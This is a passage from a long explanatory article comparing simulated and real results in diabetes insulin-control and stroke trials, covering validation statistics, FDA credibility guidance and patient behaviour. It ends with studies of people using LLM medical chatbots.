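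The model reproduced the recorded glucose to within 0.25%, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because it had about four adjustable values per measurement (7,391 measurements over 29,777 hours of stays). The median error in predicting glucose an hour ahead, 3.5%, is more informative. To test whether the S_I values would hold under a different treatment, Chase and colleagues ran the intensive protocol on virtual patients from the conventional group, and the conventional protocol on virtual patients from the intensive group.

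Simulated median glucose was lower under the intensive protocol than under the conventional one, by 38 mg/dL in virtual patients based on the intensive group and by 40 mg/dL in those based on the conventional group. The real groups differed by 34 mg/dL. Chase and colleagues concluded that the study "fully validates" their virtual patients.

The simulated and real glucose levels agree well, partly because of how this kind of protocol works. Nurses raise the insulin drip when glucose is above the target and reduce or stop it when glucose is too low, so glucose will end up near the target in almost any model where insulin lowers glucose. The insulin dose is a harder test, and the simulated doses matched the real ones poorly. Real patients in the intensive group received a median of 1.4 units an hour. Under the same protocol, their virtual copies received 2.5 units, and virtual copies of the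 conventional group received 4.5.

Chase and colleagues give two reasons why the simulated insulin doses differed from the actual ones. Staff measured glucose about half as often as the intensive protocol required. Each high reading raises the drip rate by a step, so insulin climbed faster in the simulation. The conventional group had also received 2.6 times as much carbohydrate as the intensive group, and its virtual patients kept that diet. Both explanations are reasonable, but they don't make the simulated doses a good forecast of what nurses would give.

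The comparison also lost some of the protection of randomisation, because the team had to drop patients whose records were too sparse. This removed 33 of 175 patients from the intensive group and 106 of 175 from the conventional group. The remaining groups were still similar in severity of illness and starting glucose.

Resalat and colleagues compared their virtual population with 20 adults who had each used an automated system twice for three and a half days, once with insulin alone and once with insulin and glucagon. For each adult, they generated a virtual patient with a similar weight and daily insulin requirement, then ran the same controller on these virtual patients with the same meals.

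| | Time in range: simulated | Time in range: real | Time below range: simulated | Time below range: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin alone | 78.1% | 74.3% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Insulin and glucagon | 75.6% | 71.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Effect of adding glucagon | −2.5 points | −2.4 points | −2.5 points | −1.5 points |

Simulated time in range was almost 4 percentage points too high in both arms, so the errors cancelled and the simulated effect of glucagon on this measure was almost exactly right. But the virtual patients spent too much time below range on insulin alone and too little with glucagon, which made glucagon look more protective than it was.

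The averages also hid large errors for individuals. With insulin alone, a virtual patient's time in range differed from that of the matching person by an average of 8.4 percentage points, or two hours a day. Time in range also varied too little among the virtual patients, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points against 8.1 in the real group. *Improving glycemic control in critically ill patients*, a review of glucose control in intensive care, likewise states that simulations on generic virtual patients are valid only for predicting a group's response.

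Resalat and colleagues describe an earlier check of the UVA/Padova simulator whose method can make a model look more accurate than it is. The simulator's builders gave all 100 virtual adults the insulin that 24 real patients had received, then kept the virtual adults whose results came closest to each patient's. This can show that the virtual population contains someone like each patient, but not that anyone could have picked the right virtual adult before seeing the result.

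### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Resalat and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in outcome between their virtual patients and real ones, and concluded from this that the two performed comparably. For time in range with insulin alone, the difference was 3.8 points, with a p-value of 0.11. If simulation and reality agreed perfectly, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time. This does not mean there is an 11% or 89% chance that they agree.

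The p-value also depends on how many people take part. With the same 3.8-point difference and the same variability, a study of five people would have given a p-value of about 0.45 and a study of eighty about 0.001. A team could therefore get a non-significant difference, and call it agreement, by studying fewer people. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, make this criticism of large replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication. They point out that such a success is virtually always achievable with small enough samples.

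A simulator with scattered errors has the same unfair advantage, because the scatter makes its average less certain and a significant difference from real data harder to find. Resalat and colleagues also ran a free version of the UVA/Padova simulator on ten of the meal records, using only a day without exercise. Real time in range was 74.5%, compared with 82.6% in their own model and 69.6% in UVA/Padova. UVA/Padova had the more reassuring p-value for the difference from the real figure, 0.67 against 0.16. Its average was closer, but its errors for individuals were much larger, averaging 33.4 percentage points, or eight hours a day, compared with 15.8 points for their model.

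An equivalence test assumes at the start that two results differ by at least a margin that matters, and the data have to rule that out, whereas an ordinary test assumes at the start that they are the same. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the most common version, two one-sided tests. The researcher sets the margin at the smallest difference that anyone would care about, then tests separately whether the true difference is below the upper limit and above the lower one. Both tests have to succeed. With the usual 5% error rate for each, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

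The difference and p-value that Resalat and colleagues report imply a 90% interval from about −0.1 to 7.7 points of time in range. If the margin is 5 points, or 72 minutes a day, the upper end is outside it, so the data can't rule out that their simulator overstates time in range by more than 5 points. The study was also too small to have much chance of getting an interval inside the margin. Even if the simulator had been exactly right on average, the study would have needed nearly 40 people for an 80% chance of doing so.

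Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that the results differ, because a small study may fail to show either a difference or equivalence. *Retesting the Hypothesis of a Clinical Randomized Controlled Trial* (Merry, Hannam and colleagues, 2017) showed neither. The team had run a clinical trial of a new system for giving drugs in anaesthesia, then repeated it in a simulated workplace. In the clinic, staff made 9.1 errors per 100 drug administrations with the new system and 11.6 with the conventional one. In the simulation, the figures were 6.0 and 11.6. The conventional system's error rate was the same in both settings, but the reduction with the new system was more than twice as large in the simulation (5.6 errors per 100 administrations) as in the clinic (2.5).

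Both studies found the new system significantly better than the conventional one. As a share of the conventional error rate, the benefits differed by 27 percentage points, with an interval from −7.6 to 61.6. Six experts had said that a change of 10 to 30% would matter clinically. The interval includes both no difference and a difference twice the top of the experts' range, so Merry and colleagues did not claim that the effects were equivalent.

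### Replaying a trial with the treatments swapped

Replay simulation starts with a real person's recorded days. Researchers fit a model to reproduce the glucose record from the recorded insulin and meals. They keep the rises and falls that the model can't explain, such as those from an uncounted snack, and rerun the same days with a different treatment. The simulated days therefore include much of the irregularity that an invented scenario would lack.

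Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton (2024), in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*, tested the method on a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant uses both treatments in turn. The trial compared a hybrid closed loop with a fully closed one, which needs no meal entries. The team built 64 replay simulators, one for each participant in each mode, and used each one to simulate the other mode. Each simulated result could then be compared with the same participant's trial record in that mode.

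Time in range with the hybrid system was 84.89% in replay and 84.31% in the trial. With the fully closed loop, it was 76.58% and 77.41%. The intervals for the differences were −3.96 to 2.79 points and −2.54 to 4.20 points, and both results passed the equivalence test. The reported p-values match those that a 5-point margin would produce, and Resalat's data would have failed a test with that margin.

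A developer with records from only one of the two systems could have used replay to estimate the benefit. Replay of the fully closed-loop records predicted a gain of 7.5 points from switching to the hybrid system, and replay of the hybrid records predicted a loss of 7.7 points from switching the other way. The trial found a difference of 6.9 points, so replay overestimated it by 0.6 and 0.8 points, or at most about 12 minutes a day.

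Time below range failed the test, although a related score, the low blood glucose index, passed. The failure may be a matter of precision, since real time below range is a few per cent and a sensible margin for it has to be narrow. Lows may also be especially hard to simulate, because a person whose glucose is falling eats something, and the recording includes the effect of that snack. The snack stays in the replay even if the simulated treatment would have prevented the low, and any new low the treatment causes goes untreated unless the researchers add a rule for rescue carbohydrate.

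The match also came from people who were already doing well, with 77% or more of their time in range, and from two treatments that both adjust insulin automatically. Replay has to extrapolate further when the new treatment gives very different doses from the recorded one, as the invented patients A and B showed. Villa-Tamayo and colleagues think their result justifies using replay to personalise treatment. That seems fair for average time in range and moderate changes in dosing, but their test does not yet support it for the risk of lows.

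### From a simulated gain to a month at home

Researchers who reproduce a finished trial already know its result. Two algorithms for adjusting insulin settings allow a stricter check, because their developers published simulated results before testing the algorithms on patients.

Most insulin controllers rely on settings that a doctor or patient enters, such as the background insulin rate and the carbohydrate ratio. Toffanin, Visentin and colleagues, in *Towards a Run-to-Run Adaptive Artificial Pancreas*, added a layer that corrects these settings every day. For the background rate b at night, the rule for the next day is:

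b(k+1) = b(k) − b₀·k₁·T_low, if there was any low glucose

b(k+1) = b(k) + b₀·[k₂·T_high + k₃·(G_mean − 115)/115], if there was none

T_low and T_high are the percentages of the night that glucose is below 70 and above 180 mg/dL, G_mean is the average glucose, b₀ is the starting rate, and the k values in the brackets are fixed gains. The next night's insulin can increase only if glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL; otherwise it decreases. A similar rule adjusts the carbohydrate ratio for each meal.

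The team ran the controller with and without this adaptive layer on 100 virtual adults for eight weeks. Each ate 40 g of carbohydrate at 8 am, 80 g at 1 pm and 60 g at 8 pm every day. Insulin sensitivity varied at random by up to 30%, and the initial carbohydrate ratios were wrong by up to 20%. By the last week, median time in range was 91.35% with adaptation and 82.01% without. The abstract reports an increase of 11.39%, which is relative. The gain is 9.3 percentage points, the unit that trials use.

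In *Individually Adaptive Artificial Pancreas Improves Glucose Control*, Messori, Kropff and colleagues then gave the algorithm to 18 adults for a month of ordinary life. All had already used the non-adaptive version for a month, and the researchers compared the last week on each version. The table shows their results beside those from the fourth week of the simulation.

| Time in range | Simulated, without → with adaptation (median) | Patients, without → with adaptation (mean) |
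|---|---|---|
| Whole day | 83.9% → 90.9% | 61.8% → 66.9% |
| Midnight to 8 am | 100% → 100% | 64.3% → 74.0% |
| After meals (simulation) or daytime (patients) | 70.2% → 82.3% | no material difference |

The gains over the whole day were similar, 7.0 points against 5.1, but they came at different times. The virtual patients gained after meals and had nothing to gain at night, when the typical one was already in range all the time. The real patients gained almost 10 points at night and nothing by day. Comparing only the totals would therefore have made the simulator look more accurate than it was.

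The algorithm failed in the daytime because it skipped most of its updates to the carbohydrate ratio. To judge whether the ratio is right, it needs about three hours after a meal without another meal or an extra dose. In the simulation, meals were at least five hours apart. At home, patients had another meal or snack within three hours in 35% of cases and changed 26% of the recommended mealtime doses, sometimes because they were about to exercise. The algorithm skipped its update whenever this happened, and only 23% of the updates to the ratio went through. Toffanin and colleagues had foreseen such events and written the rule for skipping updates, but the rule rarely applied in the simulation.

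At night, people ate and intervened much less, and 62% of updates succeeded. The simulation understated the night-time benefit because it started from perfect nights, which left no room for improvement. The size of the real gain is uncertain, though. Everyone completed the two months in the same order, so practice with the system could account for some of the gain. The volunteers had already completed two earlier studies with the system. The p-value was 0.09 for the whole-day gain and 0.03 for the night-time gain.

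### Thirteen weeks of automatic adjustment

The other adaptive algorithm was tested both in simulation and in a randomised trial. In *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas*, Shi, Dassau and Doyle (2018) simulated its use on 111 virtual adults in three scenarios, each with disturbances from daily life and deliberately wrong initial settings. They report that it improved time in range in all three scenarios without causing a risk of low glucose.

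Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues (2022), in *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery*, tested an automated insulin delivery system that adjusted its own settings weekly. Thirty-five adults each used it for 13 weeks and a pump and glucose sensor for 13 weeks, in random order. Average time in range was 69% with the automated system and 66% with the pump. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 6.

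The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 8 points. Although the result was not statistically significant, 8 lies outside the confidence interval, so a gain that large is unlikely. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* describes a small trial of a system that detects meals by itself. Time in range was 9.1 points higher than with the older algorithm, also without statistical significance, but the interval ran from −1.5 to 22.9, which is compatible with anything from slight harm to a very large benefit. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends confidence intervals because a p-value alone can't distinguish these two situations.

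Pinsker and colleagues did find less low glucose, with a median time below range of 1.6% on the automated system and 3.0% on the pump. The adjusted difference of 1.5 points is about 20 minutes a day. But they doubt that adaptation caused the reduction, because time below range hardly changed as the weekly adjustments accumulated. Time in range fell over the same weeks, from 75% during the first adaptation to 66% during the last.

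Over 13 weeks, the system raised the typical carbohydrate ratio by 45%. Someone who began with one unit of insulin per 10 g would have received 5 units for a 50 g meal at the start and about 3.4 at the end. Pinsker and colleagues say that the adaptation put too much weight on avoiding low glucose. In the published design of Shi and colleagues, once a ratio has led to a risk of lows, the algorithm can't go back below it. If the trial version kept that rule, every low caused by exercise or a miscounted meal would have permanently raised this floor.

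The gap between simulated and clinical benefit can't be calculated here because the simulation and the trial made different comparisons. The virtual patients started with deliberately wrong settings, so the algorithm had a known error to correct. The trial's participants already had good control, with an average HbA1c of 6.9% at enrolment, and the trial compared the automated system with a pump whose settings clinic staff could still change, which they did 37 times. The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole system and could not isolate the effect of adaptation. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, a more recent Canadian trial of an app for people who inject insulin, avoided this problem by giving the control group the same app without the weekly updates.

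The 13-week results look more favourable among the 21 participants who used the sensor and the automated mode more than 80% of the time. Their gain was 5 points (p = 0.002). But people who keep a device running may differ from those who don't, and randomisation can't correct for a choice made afterwards. The trial also doesn't rule out that a better version of the idea could work. Healio's *Insulin pump with adaptive therapy settings improved time in range* (2023) reports, from a conference talk, gains in time in range and HbA1c at 13 weeks with another system that changes its own settings.

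### One simulation that erred in both directions

Errors can differ by outcome within a single simulation, as in one study of stroke. In most strokes a clot blocks an artery to the brain, and doctors try to reopen it before too much tissue dies. *In silico trials of acute ischemic stroke* (Miller, Padmos and colleagues, 2025) simulated blood flow and tissue death in virtual patients, then used a statistical model to predict who would be living independently after 90 days. The study compared 256 virtual patients with 129 real ones from MR CLEAN, a Dutch trial of treatment inside the artery.

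In the simulation, the average volume of dead tissue was 90.6 mL when the artery stayed blocked and 39.0 mL when it reopened. In the patients, it was 79.5 mL and 50.7 mL. Each simulated average was within 12 mL of the real one, but the first was too high and the second too low, so the simulated reduction was 57%, compared with 36% in the patients.

For independence, the simulation instead underestimated the benefit. The simulated share of independent patients rose from 36% to 55% when the artery reopened, a gain of 19 points. The real share rose from 24% to 53%, a gain of 29. The simulation overestimated independence by only 2 points among patients whose arteries reopened but by 12 points among the others, which made the benefit look smaller.

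Miller and colleagues suggest several reasons why their simulation overstated the effect on dead tissue. It treated an artery as fully open or fully blocked, while some real patients in the "blocked" group had partial flow. It also left out how long the procedure takes, a median of 63 minutes in a Dutch registry. Fewer of the virtual patients had good backup circulation, 17.2% against 36.5% of real patients.

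One weakness of the comparison is that the real patients were grouped by whether the artery had reopened, not at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The estimates are also rough because there were only 129 patients. The 29-point gain in independence has a 95% interval from roughly 13 to 45 points, which includes the simulated 19. To judge the volumes, the researchers drew repeated samples of 256 from about 65 patients in each group, which makes the real averages look about twice as precise as they are. The pattern of errors is believable, but the data don't establish the size of either error.

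Taken together, the paired comparisons look like this. All benefits are improvements, and the units differ by row.

| Source | Treatment and outcome | Simulated benefit | Benefit in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The identifiable virtual patient model* | Half dose at meals: lower peak glucose | 26 mg/dL | 32 mg/dL |
| Chase and colleagues | Intensive protocol: lower median glucose | 38 to 40 mg/dL | 34 mg/dL |
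| Resalat and colleagues | Added glucagon: less time below range | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Villa-Tamayo and colleagues | Hybrid instead of fully closed loop: more time in range | 7.5 to 7.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Toffanin and colleagues; Messori and colleagues | Daily adaptation: more time in range | 7.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Merry and colleagues | New drug system: fewer errors per 100 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
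| Miller and colleagues | Reopened artery: less dead tissue | 57% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | Reopened artery: more independent patients | 19 points | 29 points |

The simulated benefit is larger in six of the eight rows, though chance could explain several of the differences. The table probably makes the simulations look more accurate than they are. In most rows, researchers were testing their own model against results they could already see, and a team whose model fails badly has less reason to publish. The table also omits the 13-week trial, which had the most disappointing result of all, because it has no matching simulated figure.

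Forecasting models can also look better in simulation. In *Clinically accurate prediction of glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes*, Amar, Shilo and colleagues (2020) built a model from the records of 141 patients and also tried it on data from the UVA/Padova simulator. The model was more accurate on the simulated data, and they warn that such data may overestimate real-life performance.

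### What regulators accept

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in place of animal trials, but developers still had to run human trials. Later descriptions sometimes overstate what the decision meant. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* credits the simulator with "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability" in the same passage that mentions the FDA's approval. The decision is weak support for that claim, because replacing a test on dogs or pigs is a much lower bar than predicting how much patients will benefit.

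Engineers describe what a model is good for more carefully, by stating its context of use, which is the question the model will help to answer and the part its output will play in the answer. This idea is central to V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging computational models of medical devices. Miller and colleagues followed the standard. Their stated context was to simulate large groups with and without a reopened artery and predict the difference in dead tissue and disability. They judged credibility separately for each outcome. They had high confidence in the overall shift in disability but warned that the simulation may overstate the reduction in dead tissue.

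The FDA adopted the same approach in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, finalized in November 2023. The guidance covers models built from physical or physiological equations, but not those that learn purely from data. How much evidence a developer needs depends on how heavily the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Using an insulin simulator to help engineers choose between two prototypes before a supervised trial carries little risk by this measure. The risk would be much higher if a company used the simulator as its only evidence that a new controller causes fewer lows, the outcome on which the replay method failed its equivalence test.

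The FDA took two similar steps for drugs in 2025, though neither covers insulin-dosing software. In January it published draft guidance on using artificial intelligence to support decisions about drugs and biological products, which also asks developers to define a context of use and assess the model's risk. In April it announced a plan to reduce animal testing for antibodies and other drugs, partly by using computational models instead. That plan again concerns the step before human testing.

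The FDA's rules for interoperable automated glycaemic controllers, software that adjusts insulin from sensor readings, still require clinical data that represent the intended users and conditions of use. Researchers may also need permission to study such software in people. Pinsker and colleagues needed FDA approval of the protocol for their 13-week trial, although a simulation study of the adaptation system already existed. In Canada, the researchers behind the app with weekly dose updates needed an Investigational Testing Authorization from Health Canada, which regulates the app as a class II medical device.

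## What changes when real people and devices take part?

Most virtual patients eat on schedule and take every dose. The daily adaptation algorithm did well on virtual adults whose meals never varied, then skipped most of its daytime updates when real patients snacked and changed their doses. Behaviour like this can make results vary more, which makes the average benefit harder for a trial to detect without changing its size. It can also worsen the results of one treatment more than the other, which changes the average benefit.

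*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison*, a simulated trial of the long-acting insulins glargine and degludec, shows how much variation a simulation can leave out. The researchers, some of whom worked for Sanofi, which makes glargine, simulated 100 patients for 12 weeks on each insulin. These virtual patients were less regular than most, with meals that varied in size and timing, carbohydrate counts that were sometimes wrong, and differences between injections in the share of insulin that reached the blood. But they took a dose with every meal, followed the rule for raising their long-acting insulin exactly, and never snacked at night or exercised.

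Glargine and degludec kept glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL, a narrower range than the usual one, for almost the same share of the day. The shares were 39.5% with glargine and 38.9% with degludec under one dosing rule, and 56.8% and 57.4% under another. Glucose swings differed a little. With morning injections under the first rule, the within-day standard deviation of glucose was 38.0 mg/dL on glargine and 40.8 on degludec (p < 0.001).

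A difference of 2.8 mg/dL can be statistically significant when every virtual patient goes through the same weeks on both insulins. Most real trials of long-acting insulin would give each person only one of the two. The researchers therefore split their virtual population at random into two groups of 50, repeated this 100 times, and found a significant difference in only 17 of the splits. They warn that small differences "may disappear in a less standardized setting of a clinical trial". They also tested whether glargine was no worse than degludec on the main outcome, but used a generous margin of 8 percentage points, or nearly two hours a day.

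### Meals, doses and corrections

Miscounting carbohydrates is the best-measured patient error. In *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy*, Amorim, Miranda and colleagues (2024) describe a study of adults with type 1 diabetes whose estimates were off by an average of 15.4 g per meal, about 20% of the carbohydrate. They underestimated 63% of meals, and those with larger errors had larger swings in glucose. For the 2013 virtual adults, an undercount of 15.4 g would mean almost one unit too little insulin and glucose nearly 40 mg/dL too high once the meal is absorbed. Adolescents do no better. In a group of 140, 86% estimated to within 20 g per meal but only 42% to within 10 g.

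Simulations that include carbohydrate miscounting tend to understate it. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, virtual adults misjudged their carbohydrate by up to 20%. If those errors were spread evenly over the range, the average error would be 10%, half the measured average, and overcounts would balance undercounts. Real people undercount more often than they overcount, so they are short of insulin more often than such a simulation implies.

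Errors in carbohydrate counting should favour automation. After an undercount, a hybrid closed loop detects the rise in glucose and adds insulin, whereas a pump on a fixed schedule does not. The advantage is smaller after an overcount, because the loop can cut the background insulin but can't remove a dose already given. The advantage also depends on how well the comparison group counts. Amorim and colleagues report a test of GoCARB, an app that estimates carbohydrate from photographs, in which the average error was 12.3 g with the app and 27.9 g without it. An automated system would have less to correct in people who used such an app.

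Skipping a dose does more harm, as it did for the invented patients A and B when they took no insulin with a meal. Suppose someone skips one mealtime dose every other day, and each skipped dose reduces time in range by three hours on an ordinary pump but by an hour and a half with automation. Time in range then falls by 6.3 percentage points on the ordinary pump and by 3.1 with automation, so the benefit of automation is about 3 points larger than in a simulation where nobody skips a dose.

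A late dose can help or harm. If someone forgets to dose, the loop starts adding insulin as glucose rises, so taking the full dose later may give them too much.

Extra corrections carry the same risk. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, two units are enough to bring it from 200 mg/dL to a target of 120. But if the algorithm has already given those two units and the impatient user injects two more with a pen, which the pump can't detect, glucose will fall toward 40 mg/dL, a dangerous low. A simulation in which patients always leave dosing to the algorithm omits this risk and so overstates the system's safety.

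People also eat more often than most simulations allow. *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* (Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton, 2017) used a month of records from 56 pump users. Half of the gaps between meals were shorter than 3.16 hours, and one in twenty was under 25 minutes. If the developers of the daily adaptation algorithm had simulated meals like these, they would have seen many of its updates fail.

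Exercise can reduce or increase the benefit of automated insulin delivery. An algorithm can stop the pump when glucose starts to fall, but it can't withdraw the insulin already under the skin, so much of the benefit may disappear during exercise. That night, when lows are still a risk, the algorithm can reduce insulin hour by hour while the user sleeps. A simulation without exercise misses both effects.

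### Sensors, tubing and the off switch

A wrong glucose reading leads to a wrong dose. Campos-Náñez and colleagues simulated 43 commercial finger-prick meters, each with its published errors, on 100 virtual adults who took their own readings and chose their own doses.

| Meter | Average bias | HbA1c | Severe lows per person in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads too high | +23.6 mg/dL | 8.4% | 2.3 |
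| Error-free | 0 | 8.8% | 1.4 |
| Reads too low | −21.9 mg/dL | 9.2% | 1.0 |

A meter that reads too high prompts extra insulin, so average glucose improves while severe lows become more common. Judged by HbA1c alone, the faulty meter would look better. Random error without bias hardly changed HbA1c but increased severe lows. The team estimated severe lows from a risk index rather than by simulating emergencies.

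Continuous sensors raise the same problem more often. The virtual adults took about eight finger-prick readings a day, while an automated system that doses every five minutes acts on 288 sensor readings. A sensor that reads too high for a week would introduce its error into every dose that week, which would reduce or even reverse the safety advantage of automation.

When a sensor stops sending readings, the system has to go back to a preset insulin rate. If automation adds 10 percentage points to time in range while it runs, and it runs 70% of the time, the average gain is 7 points. This assumes automation would have helped just as much during the lost hours. If a sensor comes off during a football match, when insulin is hardest to dose, the loss would be larger.

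The thin tube that carries insulin under the skin can also kink or come loose. Glucose then rises, and the algorithm increases the dose while still counting insulin that never arrived. The virtual adults used about 42 units a day, so they would miss roughly ten units during a six-hour blockage, but the simulator's pump model doesn't include blockages. Blockages affect every pump user, with or without automation, so they may change little in a comparison of two pump treatments. They matter more in a comparison with injections, because people who inject have no tube to block.

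People can also switch the system off. In the 13-week trial of automatic adjustment, only 21 of the 35 participants used both the sensor and the automated mode more than 80% of the time, although they were volunteers under regular supervision. Ordinary users have more reason to stop using a system. The first commercial hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, required regular finger-prick calibrations and could revert to manual mode, and some users abandoned it.

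Simulated trials normally keep every virtual patient on the system until the end. If a system adds 9 points while in use, and a quarter of its users stop after the first month of a three-month trial, those who stop gain an average of 3 points over the three months, and all users gain an average of 7.5. A trial's result therefore depends on how it counts the people who stop.

### Simulating the decisions as well

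Some simulators include a model of the patient's decisions. The glargine comparison took its meal patterns and counting errors from a patient-decision simulator published in 2018. Campos-Náñez and colleagues built their own model from four parts, covering meals, insulin doses, finger pricks and the treatment of lows. Each meal is drawn at random from recorded meals that followed one of similar size at a similar time of day. The virtual adult may ignore or delay the dose. After two hours above 220 mg/dL, there is a fixed chance of a finger prick and a correction. The virtual adult is more likely to notice a low as glucose falls, and eats an amount that depends on body weight to treat it. At 65 mg/dL, a 90 kg adult eats 18 g of carbohydrate.

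Each virtual adult had the same sequence of meals and lapses with every meter, and the whole study covered more than 10,000 simulated patient-years.

Adding behaviour made glucose control much worse than in most simulations, and probably worse than in real life. With a perfect meter, the virtual adults averaged an HbA1c of 8.8%, while the 56 people whose records supplied the behaviour averaged 7.7%. By the rule of thumb that half a point of HbA1c corresponds to 10 percentage points of time in range, that is a difference of about 22 percentage points. The comparisons between meters may still be right, since the same error affects all of them. But simulated people who forget doses don't necessarily have the same glucose control as real people who forget them, so a developer has to check the result against real glucose records, as with any other part of the model.

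Modelling how people follow advice can also change which treatment looks best. *Personalized Glucose Management With AI* (Hotta, Kytö and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that advises people how much carbohydrate to eat at a meal and how long to walk afterwards. It chooses from 60 combinations of carbohydrate limits (10 to 100 g) and walks (5 to 30 minutes). If everyone obeyed, the strictest advice would give the lowest glucose after every meal, so there would be no reason to personalise it.

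Their algorithm first predicts what the person will do when given advice. For example, someone told to eat at most 60 g might eat 70 g. It then predicts glucose from that behaviour and picks the advice with the best expected result. After each batch of meals, it updates both predictions with what the person did and how their glucose responded.

This beat randomly chosen advice in simulation. In a test on six healthy people without diabetes, the glucose response was 23% better on average than with random advice. The sample is too small to confirm the size of the gain, and Hotta and colleagues call for longer studies in patients.

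### People who ask a chatbot

Medical chatbots depend on the user even more, because the user decides what to tell the chatbot and what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

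Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

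They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In a further test, they replaced the participants with language models told to act as the patient and consult the chatbot.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

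People who used a chatbot were no better at choosing a course of action than the control group, which used ordinary sources, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that slightly under half of the control group's responses named one. On this task, simulated users would have made chatbots look more than ten percentage points better than ordinary sources, but real people did more than ten points worse with chatbots.

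The transcripts show that accuracy was lost during the conversations with users. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip this information-gathering stage because they give the model a case that someone has already organized.

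The other loss of accuracy came after the chatbot answered. It typically suggested about two conditions, and the user had to choose among them. Only 34% of the suggested conditions were correct, compared with 39% of those users finally listed, so users did only slightly better than if they had repeated every suggestion. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

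The simulated users predicted poorly which scenarios would cause trouble. Perfect prediction would have given a slope of 1, meaning that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated users would also be 10 points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and zero or slightly negative for the conditions. Simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Running more simulated conversations would have made the estimates more precise without correcting them.

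Licensing-exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with the models. The models often scored over 80% on questions about the same conditions, yet in several of these cases people using the same models scored under 20%.

The participants in the study were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than worried patients would, or thought more clearly. The three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say newer ones may do better.

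Simulated users err in a similar way outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, which raised the success rates of the software they were testing. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which uses 1,000 real conversations as its standard, also warns of optimistic results. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of search assistants, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Telling the simulator to write more like a person didn't fix its behaviour, but retraining it did.

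### Newer chatbots, and what their tests leave out

Several tests of newer models leave out people. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave OpenAI's health tool 60 written cases under 16 conditions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined this result with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They averaged 63.6% with the original test's exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them, so the format of the test accounts for some of the failures. But researchers also wrote the patient-style messages, and Bean's participants often left out details that a researcher would include.

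Google has run larger studies with real users. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,917 people to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot in the Fitbit app. One version let the user lead the conversation, and four interviewed the user before suggesting diagnoses. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Only 1,228 people later reported getting a diagnosis from a clinician, and the researchers counted a response as accurate if one of its five suggestions matched that diagnosis.

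This suggests that, by asking questions, a chatbot can recover much of the information that Bean's participants failed to provide. It doesn't show whether users then pick the right suggestion or seek the right care, because the study scored the chatbot's list, not the user's decision. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a Google study offered to 5,960 adults, also compared chatbots with one another. People who used the versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit more often felt prepared, and clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive. Neither study had a group without a chatbot, so neither can repeat Bean's comparison.

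Simulated users, like virtual patients, are still useful for finding faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test triage chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India, with characters based on real conversations from those countries. The researchers say that real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones, and that their method reduces the number of failures that reach users but does not eliminate them.

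### Advice that a clinician can ignore

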